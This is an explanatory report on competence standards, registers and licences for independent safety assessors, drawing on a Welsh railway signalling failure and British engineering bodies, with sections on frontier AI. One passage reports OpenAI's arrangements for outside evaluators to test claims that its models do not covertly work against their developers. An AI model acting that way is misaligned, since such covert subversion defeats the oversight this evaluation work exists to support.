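# Competence Standards and Licences for Safety Assessors, and What Frontier AI Would Need

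## What safety assessors do, and how their competence is vouched for

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as railway signalling, the protection system of a nuclear plant, or the software that flies an airliner. Whoever builds such a system has to convince other people that it is safe enough to use, and in many industries one of those people is a safety assessor, who took no part in building it. Others then rely on the assessor's judgement without being able to repeat the assessment, since passengers cannot read signalling software and often the client who paid for it cannot either. Engineers, employers and regulators therefore vouch for the people who do safety work and those who judge it, using measures such as written competence criteria, public registers and licences that expire. In the autumn of 2026, two companies that build frontier AI (the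 most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) began to let outside assessors examine their claims about the safety of their own models. They faced the same problem of trust with few of these measures in place.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), the part of its safety policy that deals with risk assessment, uses "system" to cover people, processes, infrastructure and organisational arrangements as well as machines, and the ways they interact. The ministry accepts an ordinary risk assessment for simple, routine work. Where complexity, novelty, scale or the level of risk makes that insufficient, it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case is more than a set of test results because its writers have to explain why the results, taken together, support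 the conclusion.

In Britain, those who control a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point where the cost of any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone must judge whether a risk has reached that point and, if it is still high, whether to tolerate it, because measurement cannot settle either question.

*What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a short guide by the ISA Working Group, a joint committee of British engineering and computing institutions, describes the work of an independent safety assessor. The assessor, who is separate from those who design, develop or operate the system, judges whether its safety requirements are "appropriate and adequate for the planned application" and whether the system satisfies them. Both judgements matter, since a system can meet every listed requirement and still be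 dangerous if the list is wrong. The assessor may be a person, a department or a separate firm. Some industries use the title "functional safety assessor", and British defence standards have used "auditor" for much the same role. According to the working group, independent assessment is compulsory on safety-critical railway work in the UK; elsewhere it is often only good practice.

Independence also limits how an assessor may help a client. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) allows general advice, such as how to read a standard, but bars the assessor from telling the client which design to choose, because the assessor would then have a stake in the design's success.

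### One assessment, from plan to report

The assessment of a railway signalling system in Wales is unusually well documented because the system later failed and investigators reviewed the assessor's work. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the British body that investigates railway accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). Network Rail, which owns the track, brought the pilot system fully into use on the Cambrian lines in 2011. Instead of using lineside signals, the system sends each train's permitted speed by radio to a screen in the driver's cab. Ansaldo STS supplied it. Lloyd's Register Rail, as independent safety assessor, reviewed the safety case documents before a Network Rail panel decided whether to accept them.

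An assessment begins with a plan. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) is later than the Cambrian work, but it explains the logic well. The assessor first has to understand the system, then show in writing that they are competent to assess it, explain how specialists will fill any gaps in that competence, and decide how rigorous to be. Rigour depends on coverage, which is how many strands of the safety argument the assessor examines, and depth, which is how closely they examine each one. For example, an assessor can check a calculation lightly by judging whether the answer looks plausible, or rigorously by repeating it, perhaps with a different method.

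The choice between them depends on two estimates: how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors, and how much harm the system could do at worst. For the second, the assessor cannot simply take the risk figure from the safety case, because the case may be wrong, and an assessor who trusted a falsely low figure would not look closely enough to find the mistake. Novel technology, complexity and the reuse of older components all make errors more likely, and the Cambrian project had all three. The assessor therefore has to use a good deal of judgement before examining any evidence in detail, and the client's instructions also shape that judgement. Network Rail's remit documents indicate that it had not asked the assessor to examine critically the requirements specifications for the sub-system that later failed.

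That sub-system, GEST, handled temporary speed restrictions. Signallers typed the restrictions into GEST, which passed them to the computer that sent instructions to trains. Whenever that computer restarted, it lost the restrictions and GEST had to send them again. Engineers grade safety functions on four "safety integrity levels", of which level 4 is the strictest. Speed control needed level 4, but Ansaldo STS had designed GEST to level 2. To compensate, its designers relied on a human check: after a restart, signallers compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run. The check was useful only if the screen got its information by a different path from the one used to reload the restrictions. Nobody wrote that requirement down, and in the finished software a single component both supplied the screen and reloaded the restrictions.

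Lloyd's Register Rail came close to finding the weak point. Ansaldo STS had argued that GEST was safe because it derived from a version for a new French high-speed line, and its engineers had analysed the differences between the two. The assessor raised a category 1 observation, its most serious grade, because it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the French version, and asked for one. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no separate safety case because the French railway, SNCF, had not required one. Instead, it sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signalling system. The review raised five issues relevant to GEST, all of them closed.

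Lloyd's Register Rail could then have demanded more justification, passed the matter to Network Rail's panel, or closed the observation. It closed the observation, concluding that SNCF's review showed independent assessment with nothing significant outstanding. The French design was still changing, and before that system entered service, its engineers moved the temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart. This fixed the problem in the French system but not in the Welsh one.

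On the night of 19 October 2017 the Cambrian computer restarted and GEST failed to resend the speed restrictions, but the signallers' screen showed them as in place. The next morning four trains ran without them, and one approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30. Nobody was hurt. According to RAIB, if the assessor's observation had stayed open, the panel would have seen more clearly that the supplier had departed from the normal process, and it is "possible" that the panel would then have asked for more. Ansaldo STS's own hazard analysis and Network Rail's review had also missed the flaw, but the assessor had raised the right question and then accepted an answer to a different one. Deciding whether evidence is good enough to close a question is the central judgement in this kind of work, and although a procedure can prompt that judgement, the assessor still has to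 make it.

The assessor's final product is a report. ORR, the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates Britain's railways, now expects an assessor of a significant railway change to set out the assessment plan, the scope and its limits, the checks carried out, any non-compliance found, recommendations and conclusions. The working group's code of practice adds that assessors must separate fact and evidence from opinion. The company proposing the change remains responsible for safety and makes the decision, but it must record why if it disagrees with the assessor. The code also requires an assessor who thinks a client is ignoring a danger to make best efforts to inform whoever is responsible for the system's safety.

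### Four ways to vouch for a person

Competence is the ability to do a defined task repeatedly to a recognised standard, through knowledge, skill, experience and conduct. Conduct matters a lot for assessors. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) lists behaviour alongside technical skill and knowledge of the field, including assessors' ability to notice when their independence is slipping.

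The framework does not require a certificate. Assessors document their training, qualifications and experience and justify their competence in writing for each job. The client checks these claims against CVs and training records or by interview. If a team does the work, the team as a whole must have the competence. This flexibility suits an occupation that, according to the working group, had no central list of practitioners and no single route in as of 2011. But it depends on the client's judgment, and clients often hire an assessor because they lack expertise themselves. RAIB thought that Network Rail, at the time of the Cambrian project, probably lacked the experience to review the detailed GEST requirements with enough rigour. The working group recommends that such a client take on a safety adviser to help judge the assessor, but the client then has to judge the adviser's competence.

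Third parties can take over part of that burden in four ways, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. *Assuring competency*, an article in the trade magazine Rail Engineer by a retired signalling and telecoms engineer, clearly distinguishes them.

A **qualification**, such as a degree, is kept for life without the holder doing anything further. It therefore shows only what the holder could do when they were examined, which may have been thirty years ago.

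**Registration** is entry on a professional register after review by peers. In Britain the Engineering Council keeps the national registers, and people on them may use protected titles such as Chartered Engineer. They must pay an annual fee and record their continuing professional development, and they can be removed if they persistently ignore requests for those records. Registration does not usually reserve any work for registered engineers, and it covers an engineer's general standing more than the ability to do one particular job.

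A **licence** is a time-limited permission or certificate for a named kind of work. It can lapse, or the issuer can withdraw it. The Institution of Railway Signal Engineers (IRSE) has run a licensing scheme since 1994. The scheme resulted from the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash and now covers more than 50 categories of signalling and telecoms work. To renew a licence, holders must show that they are still competent. The IRSE issues licences as a professional body, not on behalf of the state, and employers and clients rely on them as proof of competence. The term for this in standards is **certification of persons**, which means that a third party attests that an individual meets a competence standard.

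**Accreditation** is a check by a higher body that the certifying body is itself competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits the IRSE's certification arm against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. UKAS assesses the certification arm rather than individual signalling engineers, so a client who trusts UKAS need not investigate how the IRSE runs its assessments.

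### Approving a person, approving a firm

A second international standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers inspection bodies, and railway regulators use it for assessors. Under the British rules that ORR explains, an assessment body needs accreditation or official recognition for its areas of competence, and recognition can go to an organisation or an individual. Canada has a similar programme, and its standards council sets out the requirements for rail safety assessors as a companion to ISO/IEC 17020 (SCC, 2021). Such schemes usually approve a body with procedures, staff and rules on impartiality. According to the working group's code, industries that require accreditation usually have individuals checked against competence criteria, as well as the company against its quality system.

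A certificate in one person's name does not show that the employer allowed enough time or that the rest of the team knew the subject, while approval of a firm may not show whether the person it sends is competent. English landlords must have their electrical wiring inspected every five years, and the two main schemes for competent electricians assess one "qualified supervisor" per contractor, who is meant to answer for everyone else. According to Rail Engineer, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's magazine found that some supervisors were overworked and some contractors filled in inspection reports without entering the property. This was journalism rather than a survey, so it illustrates the problem but does not establish how common it is.

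A licence to do a job also does not show that its holder can assess other people's work. A technician licensed to alter signal wiring has satisfied an examiner that they can make the change safely. Judging the safety case for a whole signalling scheme requires other abilities: choosing where to look, getting information from people who may prefer not to give it, and deciding when an answer is good enough. Under the competency framework, an assessor need not be able to perform every technique under review, so long as they understand it. However, the working group expects assessors to have gained expertise in at least one technology before they build up competence in assessment.

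### Who assesses safety claims about frontier AI

A safety claim is a statement about a system's safety that a developer asks others to accept, whether or not it is part of a full safety case. The clearest current examples come from OpenAI, which signed agreements in November 2026 with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims about "subversion", meaning covert work by a model against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three are claims of absence, which assessors can support only by showing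 that their search would have found the thing if it were there. OpenAI describes these assessments as a complement to its safety cases, a term borrowed from railways and defence.

In the same month, the business journalist Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that developers still do much of the testing themselves. There are few outside evaluators. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, from the French technology site Clubic, puts the METR team at six and lists what Anthropic thinks evaluators need: expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish.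 A firm can have all four without any of its staff holding a certificate. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered criticism that its assessors' access was too narrow by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. A personal licence for assessing frontier AI seems not to exist either, though the evidence for that is indirect. For now, each developer chooses its outside assessors and judges their expertise itself, much as a railway client does when it reviews CVs.

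## Competence criteria for safety assessors: the IET documents

A client reading an assessor's CV needs a description of what a competent assessor can do. British engineers have one in a small set of documents, most of them from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the professional body for electrical engineers and related fields. The IET worked on them with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, and the British Computer Society (BCS). Much of the demand for these documents comes from an international standard that requires competent people but does not define competence.

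That standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and software controls working correctly, such as the switch that cuts power to a press when someone comes too close. As HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) quotes it, everyone involved, including managers, "should have the appropriate training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications" for their duties, and employers must document and assess competence. A committee draft of the second edition turned the "should" into a condition of compliance. According to *Competence Guidelines*, published by the 61508 Association, a membership body for users of the standard, employers must also keep refreshing and reassessing competence. Not everyone has to be an expert, but a person who installs a pressure transmitter has to be competent to install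 it.

Generowicz (2013), in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, points out that the standard does not specify how to define or assess any of this. In the 2000s several certifiers offered courses and examinations to address the gap. Generowicz, an Australian consultant who holds an expert certificate from one of them, says that "none of them" is the best measure of competence. An examination can test whether a candidate knows the standard or can calculate a failure probability, but it is not a practicable way to test whether the candidate can judge how far to trust failure-rate data or assess somebody else's competence. For those abilities he recommends evidence from the workplace, which the IET criteria call for.

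### The Blue Book and the Red Book

The IET, then called the Institution of Electrical Engineers, published the first criteria with HSE and the BCS in 1999. The IET issued the 2007 revision only as a download, according to Sandom's *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Generowicz calls the changes minor. The ISA Working Group calls these criteria the "Blue Book".

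The Blue Book divides safety work into twelve units, such as hazard and risk analysis, software, procurement and independent safety assessment. Each unit has elements, which are either tasks or attributes. The software unit, for instance, has seven tasks, including coding and analysing the code, and four attributes, including team working and openness. Every element has a written criterion for each level of competence. The 1999 document therefore let employers check a person's record against criteria for each task before any of the certificates that Generowicz compares existed.

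HSE's 2007 guidance, issued jointly with the IET and the BCS and known as the "Red Book", sets out fifteen principles for choosing competence criteria and running a system around them, but contains no criteria itself. Employers need not follow it, but those who do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law that HSE enforces. The guidance says employers should give people only work that an assessment has found them competent to do, and should empower staff to refuse anything else. It also says that people who assess competence need their own criteria and regular assessments.

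Two of HSE's warnings apply directly to assessors. The first is that certificates can shorten an employer's assessment by providing evidence, but cannot replace it. HSE suggests asking, for example, whether the examination came straight after the training, in which case it may show only short-term recall. The second is that experienced people who work well out of habit can stop noticing their limits, because the technology has changed or they have picked up bad habits, so each assessment should be valid only for a limited period.

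### What the assessor framework covers

One of the Blue Book's twelve units covered independent assessment, but it said little about how to hire an assessor. The working group's framework was written for people who are assessors, want to become one or need to hire one. It was first issued in October 2009 and reissued with minor amendments in 2013. The framework supports a rule in the group's code of practice that an assessor must be "demonstrably competent" to carry out the assessment, make judgements about safety and communicate the results.

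*Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) had already divided an assessor's competence into technical, auditing and behavioural competence, drawing on guidance that Froome's firm, Adelard, wrote for the Ministry of Defence. The ISA Working Group put auditing under technical skill and made knowledge a separate heading. It then matched each heading to elements of the Blue Book, including the fifteen in the assessment unit, ISA1 to ISA15.

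| Kind of competence | What it covers | Blue Book assessment elements |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: safety principles | How to manage risk and decide when it is low enough | ISA13 functional safety practices; ISA14 principles of functional safety assurance |
| Technical: assessing and auditing | Planning, examining evidence, following up clues | ISA1 scope and context appreciation; ISA2 assessment strategy selection; ISA3 planning; ISA4 safety auditing; ISA5 reviewing safety documentation; ISA6 assessing safety analysis |
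| Technical: general | Recording findings, running a project | ISA8 producing assessment reports |
| Behavioural | Judging, resisting influence, interviewing, integrity | ISA7 forming a judgement; ISA9 managing outcomes; ISA10 working methodically; ISA11 getting information from people; ISA12 communicating well; ISA15 integrity and standing in the profession |
| Knowledge | The technology and its field, law and standards, neighbouring disciplines | None; other units, such as software and human factors, cover part of it |

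Forming a judgement is listed here as a behavioural competence, alongside integrity and interviewing skill. That makes sense, since an assessor who knows every method can still give way to a confident supplier. But the working group also notes that buyers do not usually specify behavioural competence when they hire an assessor, and leave it to the assessor's employer. So clients do not normally ask about the ability that mattered most on the Cambrian line, which was deciding whether an answer is good enough to close a question.

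The assessment unit doesn't require knowledge of any particular technology, because it has to apply to railways, chemical plants and warships alike. The working group gives examples of such knowledge, such as signalling systems or formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification), and expects the buyer or employer to add whatever the job requires. In an established industry, they can select from existing knowledge requirements, but in a new field somebody has to write those requirements first, and the employer may also have to define the levels.

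### Supervised practitioner, practitioner, expert

The Blue Book defines its three levels by how much checking a person needs and what they can do when ordinary practice does not fit. A supervised practitioner knows enough good practice to do the work without placing "an excessive burden" on whoever checks it. They may never have worked on a safety project, so evidence from other projects can count. A practitioner has enough demonstrated experience to work without detailed supervision and keeps up with developments in the field.

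An expert understands why engineers do things in certain ways and can take overall responsibility for a task. Experts also know how earlier systems, and the arrangements for managing their safety, have failed. They have the breadth to work in novel situations and can deal with many problems under pressure without putting safety at risk. Working in novel situations requires understanding the reasons behind a method. Someone who has learned only the steps can apply them for decades to systems that suit the method, but to see that a new design breaks its assumptions, they must know those assumptions and why they were needed.

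The expert level is therefore the one that matters for any new kind of system, and it is also the hardest to examine. Generowicz reproduces the criteria for one element, defining the scope of a project. A supervised practitioner must be able to identify the main kinds of information the task requires and describe how people obtain and evaluate it. Practitioners and experts must both use design documents, working notes or minutes to show how information was collected on real projects. This clearly separates them from supervised practitioners but not from each other, so an examiner has to go back to the general definition and decide what counts as a novel situation.

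### One criterion at each level

The same approach can be applied to ISA6, assessing safety analysis. Suppose the analysis is a fault tree for a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The evidence below is an illustration, not the Blue Book's wording.

A supervised practitioner could explain that a reviewer checks whether the accident at the top of the fault tree matches one on the plant's list of hazards, whether the failure rates come from equipment in similar conditions, and whether two failures modelled as independent could have a common cause, such as a shared power supply. Evidence might be a course with an examination, plus a set of review comments that a senior colleague checked and mostly kept.

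A practitioner would bring records of assessments they had carried out, including the comments they raised, the supplier's replies and the reason for closing each comment. A single comment that revealed a shared power supply and made the supplier lower the claimed reliability would count for more than a dozen about layout. A colleague or client would confirm that the practitioner did the work.

An expert's records would have to include a case that the usual analysis did not fit. For example, a plant might stop measuring a temperature directly and use software to estimate it from other readings. Fault trees are good at tracing the effects of broken parts, but this estimate could be dangerously wrong even if every part worked. The records would show that the expert noticed this, explained why a fault tree was not enough, asked for another kind of evidence, and kept asking when the project was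 late.

Generowicz lists several rules for reviewers to apply to the evidence in such a file. It should be relevant to the criterion and the technology, sufficient to cover all the criteria, verifiably the candidate's own work, and reasonably recent. A report signed by four people, however good, does not show which of them did the thinking. HSE's sample record for a fictional "John Smith" illustrates the relevance rule. He presents a good design for controlling a sequence of operations in a car plant, but the record describes him as an experienced software designer with no specific expertise in shutdown systems. HSE also gives the example of a person competent to write engine management software, who cannot be considered fully competent to write software for a computer-based suspension until they know how suspension systems fail.

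A good file of work records shows how an assessor went about the job, but it seldom shows whether the assessor's judgement was right, because most systems never meet the conditions that would test it. In the Cambrian case, a reviewer who read Lloyd's Register Rail's correspondence about GEST before the 2017 failure would probably have taken it as evidence of a careful practitioner. The mistake became visible only after the failure.

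### Teams, plans and stricter checks

The ISA Working Group thinks it unlikely that one person could assess a complex system alone, and it wants one lead assessor, typically a Chartered Engineer or equivalent, to take charge of the team. Froome also prefers teams, partly because members can review each other's work and partly because few people have expertise in both human factors and software reliability modelling, for example. He cares most about the balance of skills and a leader who can coordinate them. HSE asks employers to set requirements for the team as a whole as well as for each role, which guards against a team of excellent specialists who all have the same expertise.

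The written justification, usually part of the assessment plan, has to start from what the particular system requires and show that the team's overall competence is sufficient. Acceptable evidence includes projects described in CVs, an examined audit course, a relevant unit of a master's degree, peer-reviewed papers and work on standards committees. Training alone is not enough. Subcontractors have to meet the same requirements, and assessors should keep reviewing what competence the job requires, since a design can change after the plan is agreed.

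The working group sets no pass mark, but it says buyers should specify and check competence more rigorously where a failure would have greater consequences, the required integrity level is higher, or the design, the design process or the application is "novel or untried". HSE similarly advises employers that as the risk from inadequate competence rises, their criteria should be more precise, their assessments more frequent and their supervision closer, and the case for bringing in an independent examiner becomes stronger.

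A buyer can insist on assessors with long records on similar systems when a familiar kind of system could do great harm. When the system is new, nobody has such a record, and HSE's point about suspension software suggests that experience with the most similar systems may carry over only in part. The rule therefore requires the strictest proof when candidates have the least relevant experience. In that case, a buyer can look for evidence that candidates have coped with other novel systems, which the expert level describes, or watch them work on a trial case. The framework allows a buyer to interview assessors but does not provide for a practical test.

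### Who checks the claims

Under the framework, assessors describe their own competence, and the buyer checks the claims only "if required". In 2005 Froome distinguished three arrangements. Assessors could present their own evidence to each project, their employers could assess them under a scheme such as the IET criteria, or an independent third party could assess them. He counted Network Rail's accreditation scheme for assessors as employer-run. The UK's only third-party scheme, CASS (Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems), had very few registrants. He concluded that projects would have to rely on employers' assessments, supplemented by the assessor's own evidence.

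Generowicz's firm, I&E Systems, adopted the IET criteria in 2004. Its engineers claim elements of competence for themselves, and a qualified assessor reviews the evidence and decides the level. Project managers match the activities on each project to elements before assigning people, and staff under supervision may not sign documents as approved. Generowicz reports that the system works well, though he is describing his own firm.

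Outside the firm, the evidence of competence that assessors must provide depends on who asks for it. A contributor to *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners* contrasted two projects. On one, which involved overhead electrical structures, the regulator asked for separate evidence of competence in design and in testing and commissioning, although the people involved might have had the same degrees. On the other, the safety documents amounted to "a hand wave at a bunch of CVs". Both projects could have used the published criteria, but the recipients differed in what they would accept. Clients who hire an assessor because they lack expertise themselves are poorly placed to demand specific evidence.

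A third party could do that checking, and the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), one of the bodies behind the working group, was developing a scheme. Rae (2014), a safety academic at the University of York who had taken part in the discussions, called it the most developed he had seen recently in a post to the same mailing list, but said he had not been involved for a while. The discussions were about safety practitioners in general, and especially the accreditation of courses, so it is unclear whether the scheme was ever meant for assessors in particular. By 2026 the website that carries SaRS's *Independent Safety Assurance Working Group (ISA WG) Report* had menu entries for registration with the Engineering Council, for training and for a body of knowledge, but none for an accreditation scheme. The scheme may have lapsed or never opened, though a website menu is weak evidence for either.

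CASS now has a register of functional safety assessors, open to active members of two associations. According to the 61508 Association's *CASS Assessors*, candidates need a proposer and a referee, and a panel of peers reviews their knowledge and experience in the scope they claim. The association states that registration does not certify personal competence. Registration depends on the candidate being well known to the people who vouch for them.

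### The 2016 code and its successors

In 2014 the IET was considering another revision, and Sandom asked the mailing list whether the Blue Book was still suitable. Rae thought it was not. He called the idea of three levels "unworkable", because what matters in safety work is the ability to do specific tasks. He gave the example of a made-up technique called "flobbing". Doing it, teaching it, buying it as an informed customer and reviewing someone else's are separate abilities, which people acquire and demonstrate in different ways. He also wanted a clearer division between general safety skills, knowledge of the field and techniques specific to that field. The assessor framework partly does this by treating assessment and knowledge separately, but it keeps the three levels.

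Rae's deeper objection was that criteria will always be too vague without an organisation to apply them. He saw no commitment from the IET to run a scheme for doing so, and argued that it should not revise the document unless it was willing to. Ellims (2014) replied that the Blue Book, flawed or not, was at least available. It gave people a starting point and helped to persuade managers, especially in start-ups and companies new to safety work, that they might need a particular set of skills. Both were probably right. The criteria help employers know what to look for, but they give outsiders much weaker assurance that an employer has checked for it.

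IPESearch's *Have your say on new IET code of practice on engineering competence* (2015) reported that the IET was making a major revision, giving more attention to human factors and consulting engineers in several countries. Sandom was the lead technical author. The resulting *Code of Practice* (2016) runs to 138 pages and covers the competence of teams as well as individuals. The IET says it helps in recruiting and appraising staff, satisfying regulators and clients, and avoiding litigation. It remained a document for employers to apply, without the accreditation that Rae had wanted.

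Many users found it daunting, according to the 61508 Association, which advises readers to take the parts they need. The detail is hard to avoid if every task is to have its own criteria and evidence, as Rae's argument implies, but it gives a small firm a great deal to read before it can assess anyone. In 2022 the IET published a much shorter document, the 20-page *Guidance Framework for Competence Management*. It describes how any engineering business can set up a competence system, but does not provide new criteria for safety assessors.

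Other recent documents do not fill that gap either. Templates from the MOD (2024), the British defence ministry, still use the Blue Book's term "Supervised Practitioner" as a minimum level for engineering posts. SFIA's *Safety engineering*, part of an international skills framework for digital work, describes a safety skill at five levels. The latest version added the lowest level for entry-level roles. In May 2026, the Engineering Council's *Industry News* (2026) announced a guide to managing competence, written for the construction sector after reforms to building safety law.

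The 2013 assessor framework appears to be the most recent British document written specifically for independent safety assessors. The IET's *Independent safety assurance (ISA) and the independent safety assurance (ISA) working group* describes a committee that meets up to four times a year and holds a seminar roughly every two years. The 2026 entry on the SaRS page for the same committee was "No meetings held recently."

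## Registration of engineers by the Engineering Council

Rae's deeper objection to the IET criteria was that no organisation had committed itself to applying them to people. For engineers in general, the Engineering Council does run a scheme that sets a national standard. Engineers who satisfy their peers that they meet it may call themselves Chartered Engineers, the title that the ISA Working Group typically expects a lead assessor to hold. According to the Engineering Council's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025*, the register held 211,574 people at the end of that year, 78% of them Chartered Engineers. That was down from 214,671 a year earlier, according to the Council's *Annual Registration Statistics Summary 2024* (2025).

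### A charter and forty institutions

The Engineering Council's authority comes from a Royal Charter, first granted in 1981, not from an Act of Parliament. Its *Charter and Bye-laws* (2023) requires it to publish standards, keep the register, protect the titles, and license and audit the bodies that assess candidates. The Privy Council, which advises the monarch on charters, must approve any change to the bye-laws.

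The Council licenses 40 professional institutions, including the IET and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), to assess their own members and nominate those who pass. It checks that the institutions apply the standard consistently, and in 2025 it carried out 13 licence reviews and 28 risk assessments. The arrangement is awkward because the 2023 charter makes the Council accountable to the institutions it audits, which are its voting members. The charter partly offsets this by having an outside body, EngineeringUK, appoint a third of the trustees.

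### What a Chartered Engineer must show

The standard is the UK Standard for Professional Engineering Competence and Commitment, or UK-SPEC. The Engineering Council's *UK-SPEC* page dates the first edition to 2003 and the current, fourth edition to August 2020. It has five areas, lettered A to E:

- A: knowledge and understanding
- B: design, development and solving engineering problems
- C: responsibility, management and leadership
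- D: communication and interpersonal skills
- E: professional commitment, which takes in codes of conduct, safe systems of work, sustainability, continuing development and ethics

Each area contains several numbered competences, from A1 to E5. The requirements for Incorporated Engineer, the title below Chartered Engineer, follow the same pattern. According to the Engineering Council's summary of the 2020 changes, *UK Standard of Professional Engineering Competence (UK-SPEC) fourth edition*, the two titles differ mainly in areas A and B.

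| Subject | Incorporated Engineer | Chartered Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Solves problems in developed technologies with well-proven techniques | Solves problems in new and established technologies and can develop new techniques |
| Application | Delivers projects using established technologies and methods | Delivers innovative products, or takes technical responsibility for complex systems |
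| Design and evaluation | Implements design solutions and contributes to evaluating them | Works out what research a task needs, and evaluates how effective the solution is |
| Leadership | Manages teams, or other people's input to their own work | Leads teams or a technical specialism |
| Safety | Understands the safety implications of the role; manages, applies and improves safe systems of work | The same |

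The last row matters most to anyone hiring a safety assessor. Chartered status adds evidence that a person can handle complexity, but the explicit safety requirement has the same wording for Chartered and Incorporated Engineers.

Competence A2 is closer to an assessor's work. The third edition asked Chartered Engineers for "creative and innovative development" of technology, which suits inventors. The fourth edition also accepts people who deal with "complex technical issues or situations with significant levels of risk". This makes it much easier for an engineer who has spent a career assessing other people's dangerous systems, and has designed nothing new, to make a case for registration.

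The 2020 edition also dropped a requirement for accountability over projects, finance and personnel. The Council explained that engineers about five years out of university do not hold that kind of accountability, and that the old wording discouraged able younger applicants. It says the level of the standard has not changed, but the title does not show that an engineer has long experience. Candidates must address every competence from A1 to E5, but where their job gives them little experience of one, they need only understand its key aspects.

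### One application

Suppose the practitioner who found the shared power supply in a chemical plant's fault tree applies to become a Chartered Engineer through SaRS. The application starts with an education check. A candidate with a recognised degree goes straight to the next stage, while one without it has an individual assessment of what they have learned at work and elsewhere. The Council treats the two routes as equal in status.

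Applicants next submit written evidence, which under SaRS (2021) guidance includes their academic qualifications and a statement of competence and commitment, set against UK-SPEC. Even a society devoted to safety and reliability therefore uses the same general standard as other engineering institutions. Our practitioner might cite the fault tree review under A2, as a complex problem with a high level of risk, and the exchange with the supplier under area D, because getting the claimed reliability lowered took persuasion. The evidence resembles what the Blue Book's assessment unit would require, but the reviewers are judging whether this person is a competent engineer, and they can do that without examining much of the person's skill as an assessor.

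Peers then interview the applicant. The Engineering Council set up a working group on AI in late 2023, and the Council's *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) records that most members of the group's registration sub-group saw the interview as a crucial "safety net". They thought that a written submission can mislead but that trained interviewers soon find the gaps in a candidate's knowledge. The Science Council, which keeps registers of scientists, had already received two portfolios clearly written by a language model, and the applicants admitted this when questioned. The IET lets applicants use AI if they declare it. Members knew of no case of a deepfake in an online interview but expected the risk to grow. These are the opinions of people who run such reviews, not measurements of how often interviewers reach the right decision.

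If the reviewers are satisfied, the institution nominates the candidate and the Council adds the candidate's name to the register. The engineer receives a certificate, which remains the Council's property and must be returned on demand.

Staying on the register takes less effort than joining it. Registrants renew through their institution, which checks only a sample of the development records they must keep. The Council introduced a minimum sample size in 2025, when nearly 900 registrants submitted records through its online system, more than ever before. Some institutions do not use that system, so the total checked was higher, but even several times as many would be a small share of the register. Renewal also does not distinguish practising engineers from those who have stopped, who presumably include many of the 37,313 registrants aged 70 or over, more than one in six of the total.

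Discipline also starts with the institution, which investigates a member under its own code of conduct. An engineer whose penalty would mean removal from the register can appeal to the Council, but only on the ground that the procedure was irregular. The Council's panel can order the institution to rehear the case, but cannot decide whether the engineer did anything wrong.

### What the title does not reserve

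According to the Engineering Council's *Our professional titles*, the titles are protected by civil law under the charter. IChemE (2018), the professional body for chemical engineers, says that it and the Council pursue unauthorised use through the courts and rely on registrants to report it. The protection covers the words "Chartered Engineer" and the letters CEng. Some British legislation requires a chartered engineer for particular tasks, but safety assessment is generally open to engineers who have never applied for registration or whose registration has lapsed. Clients who want a registered assessor usually have to specify that in the contract.

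The title is also not tied to a task or technology, so a bridge designer and a signalling engineer can both hold it even if neither has assessed a safety case. Unlike narrow schemes, however, general registration is portable. About 42,000 registrants live outside the UK, and the Council has a mutual recognition agreement with the body that represents American state licensing boards. Registration also binds engineers to a code of conduct whatever job they take next.

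### The extra register for higher-risk buildings

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017 and led to a long argument about the competence of people who design, build and manage tall residential buildings. One result was BSI's *Built environment* (2021), a code of practice. The housing ministry sponsored it, and the Engineering Council sat on its advisory group. The code sets out core criteria for skills, knowledge, experience and behaviour in building safety, for use in the competence frameworks of each trade and profession. People cannot be assessed directly against it, so each sector has to turn it into requirements for its own roles.

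Like HSE, BSI wants people to prove their competence again at intervals, and it adds that these may need to be shorter where technology or good practice changes quickly. It acknowledges that no such check can "predict future circumstances and complexities" or guarantee that two people in the same role will act alike.

The Council adapted its general standard for higher-risk buildings as UK-SPEC HRB. It published the competences in 2023, obtained the Privy Council's approval for a separate register, and launched both on 1 May 2025. By the end of that year, five of the 40 institutions had a licence to assess candidates, and the first engineers had completed registration. Tomasz Kasprus, a member of the Institution of Fire Engineers who first became chartered in 2016, describes applying again as "demonstrating current competence in a more demanding environment". His testimonial, on the Engineering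 Council's *News and insights* page, implies that his first registration did not demonstrate this.

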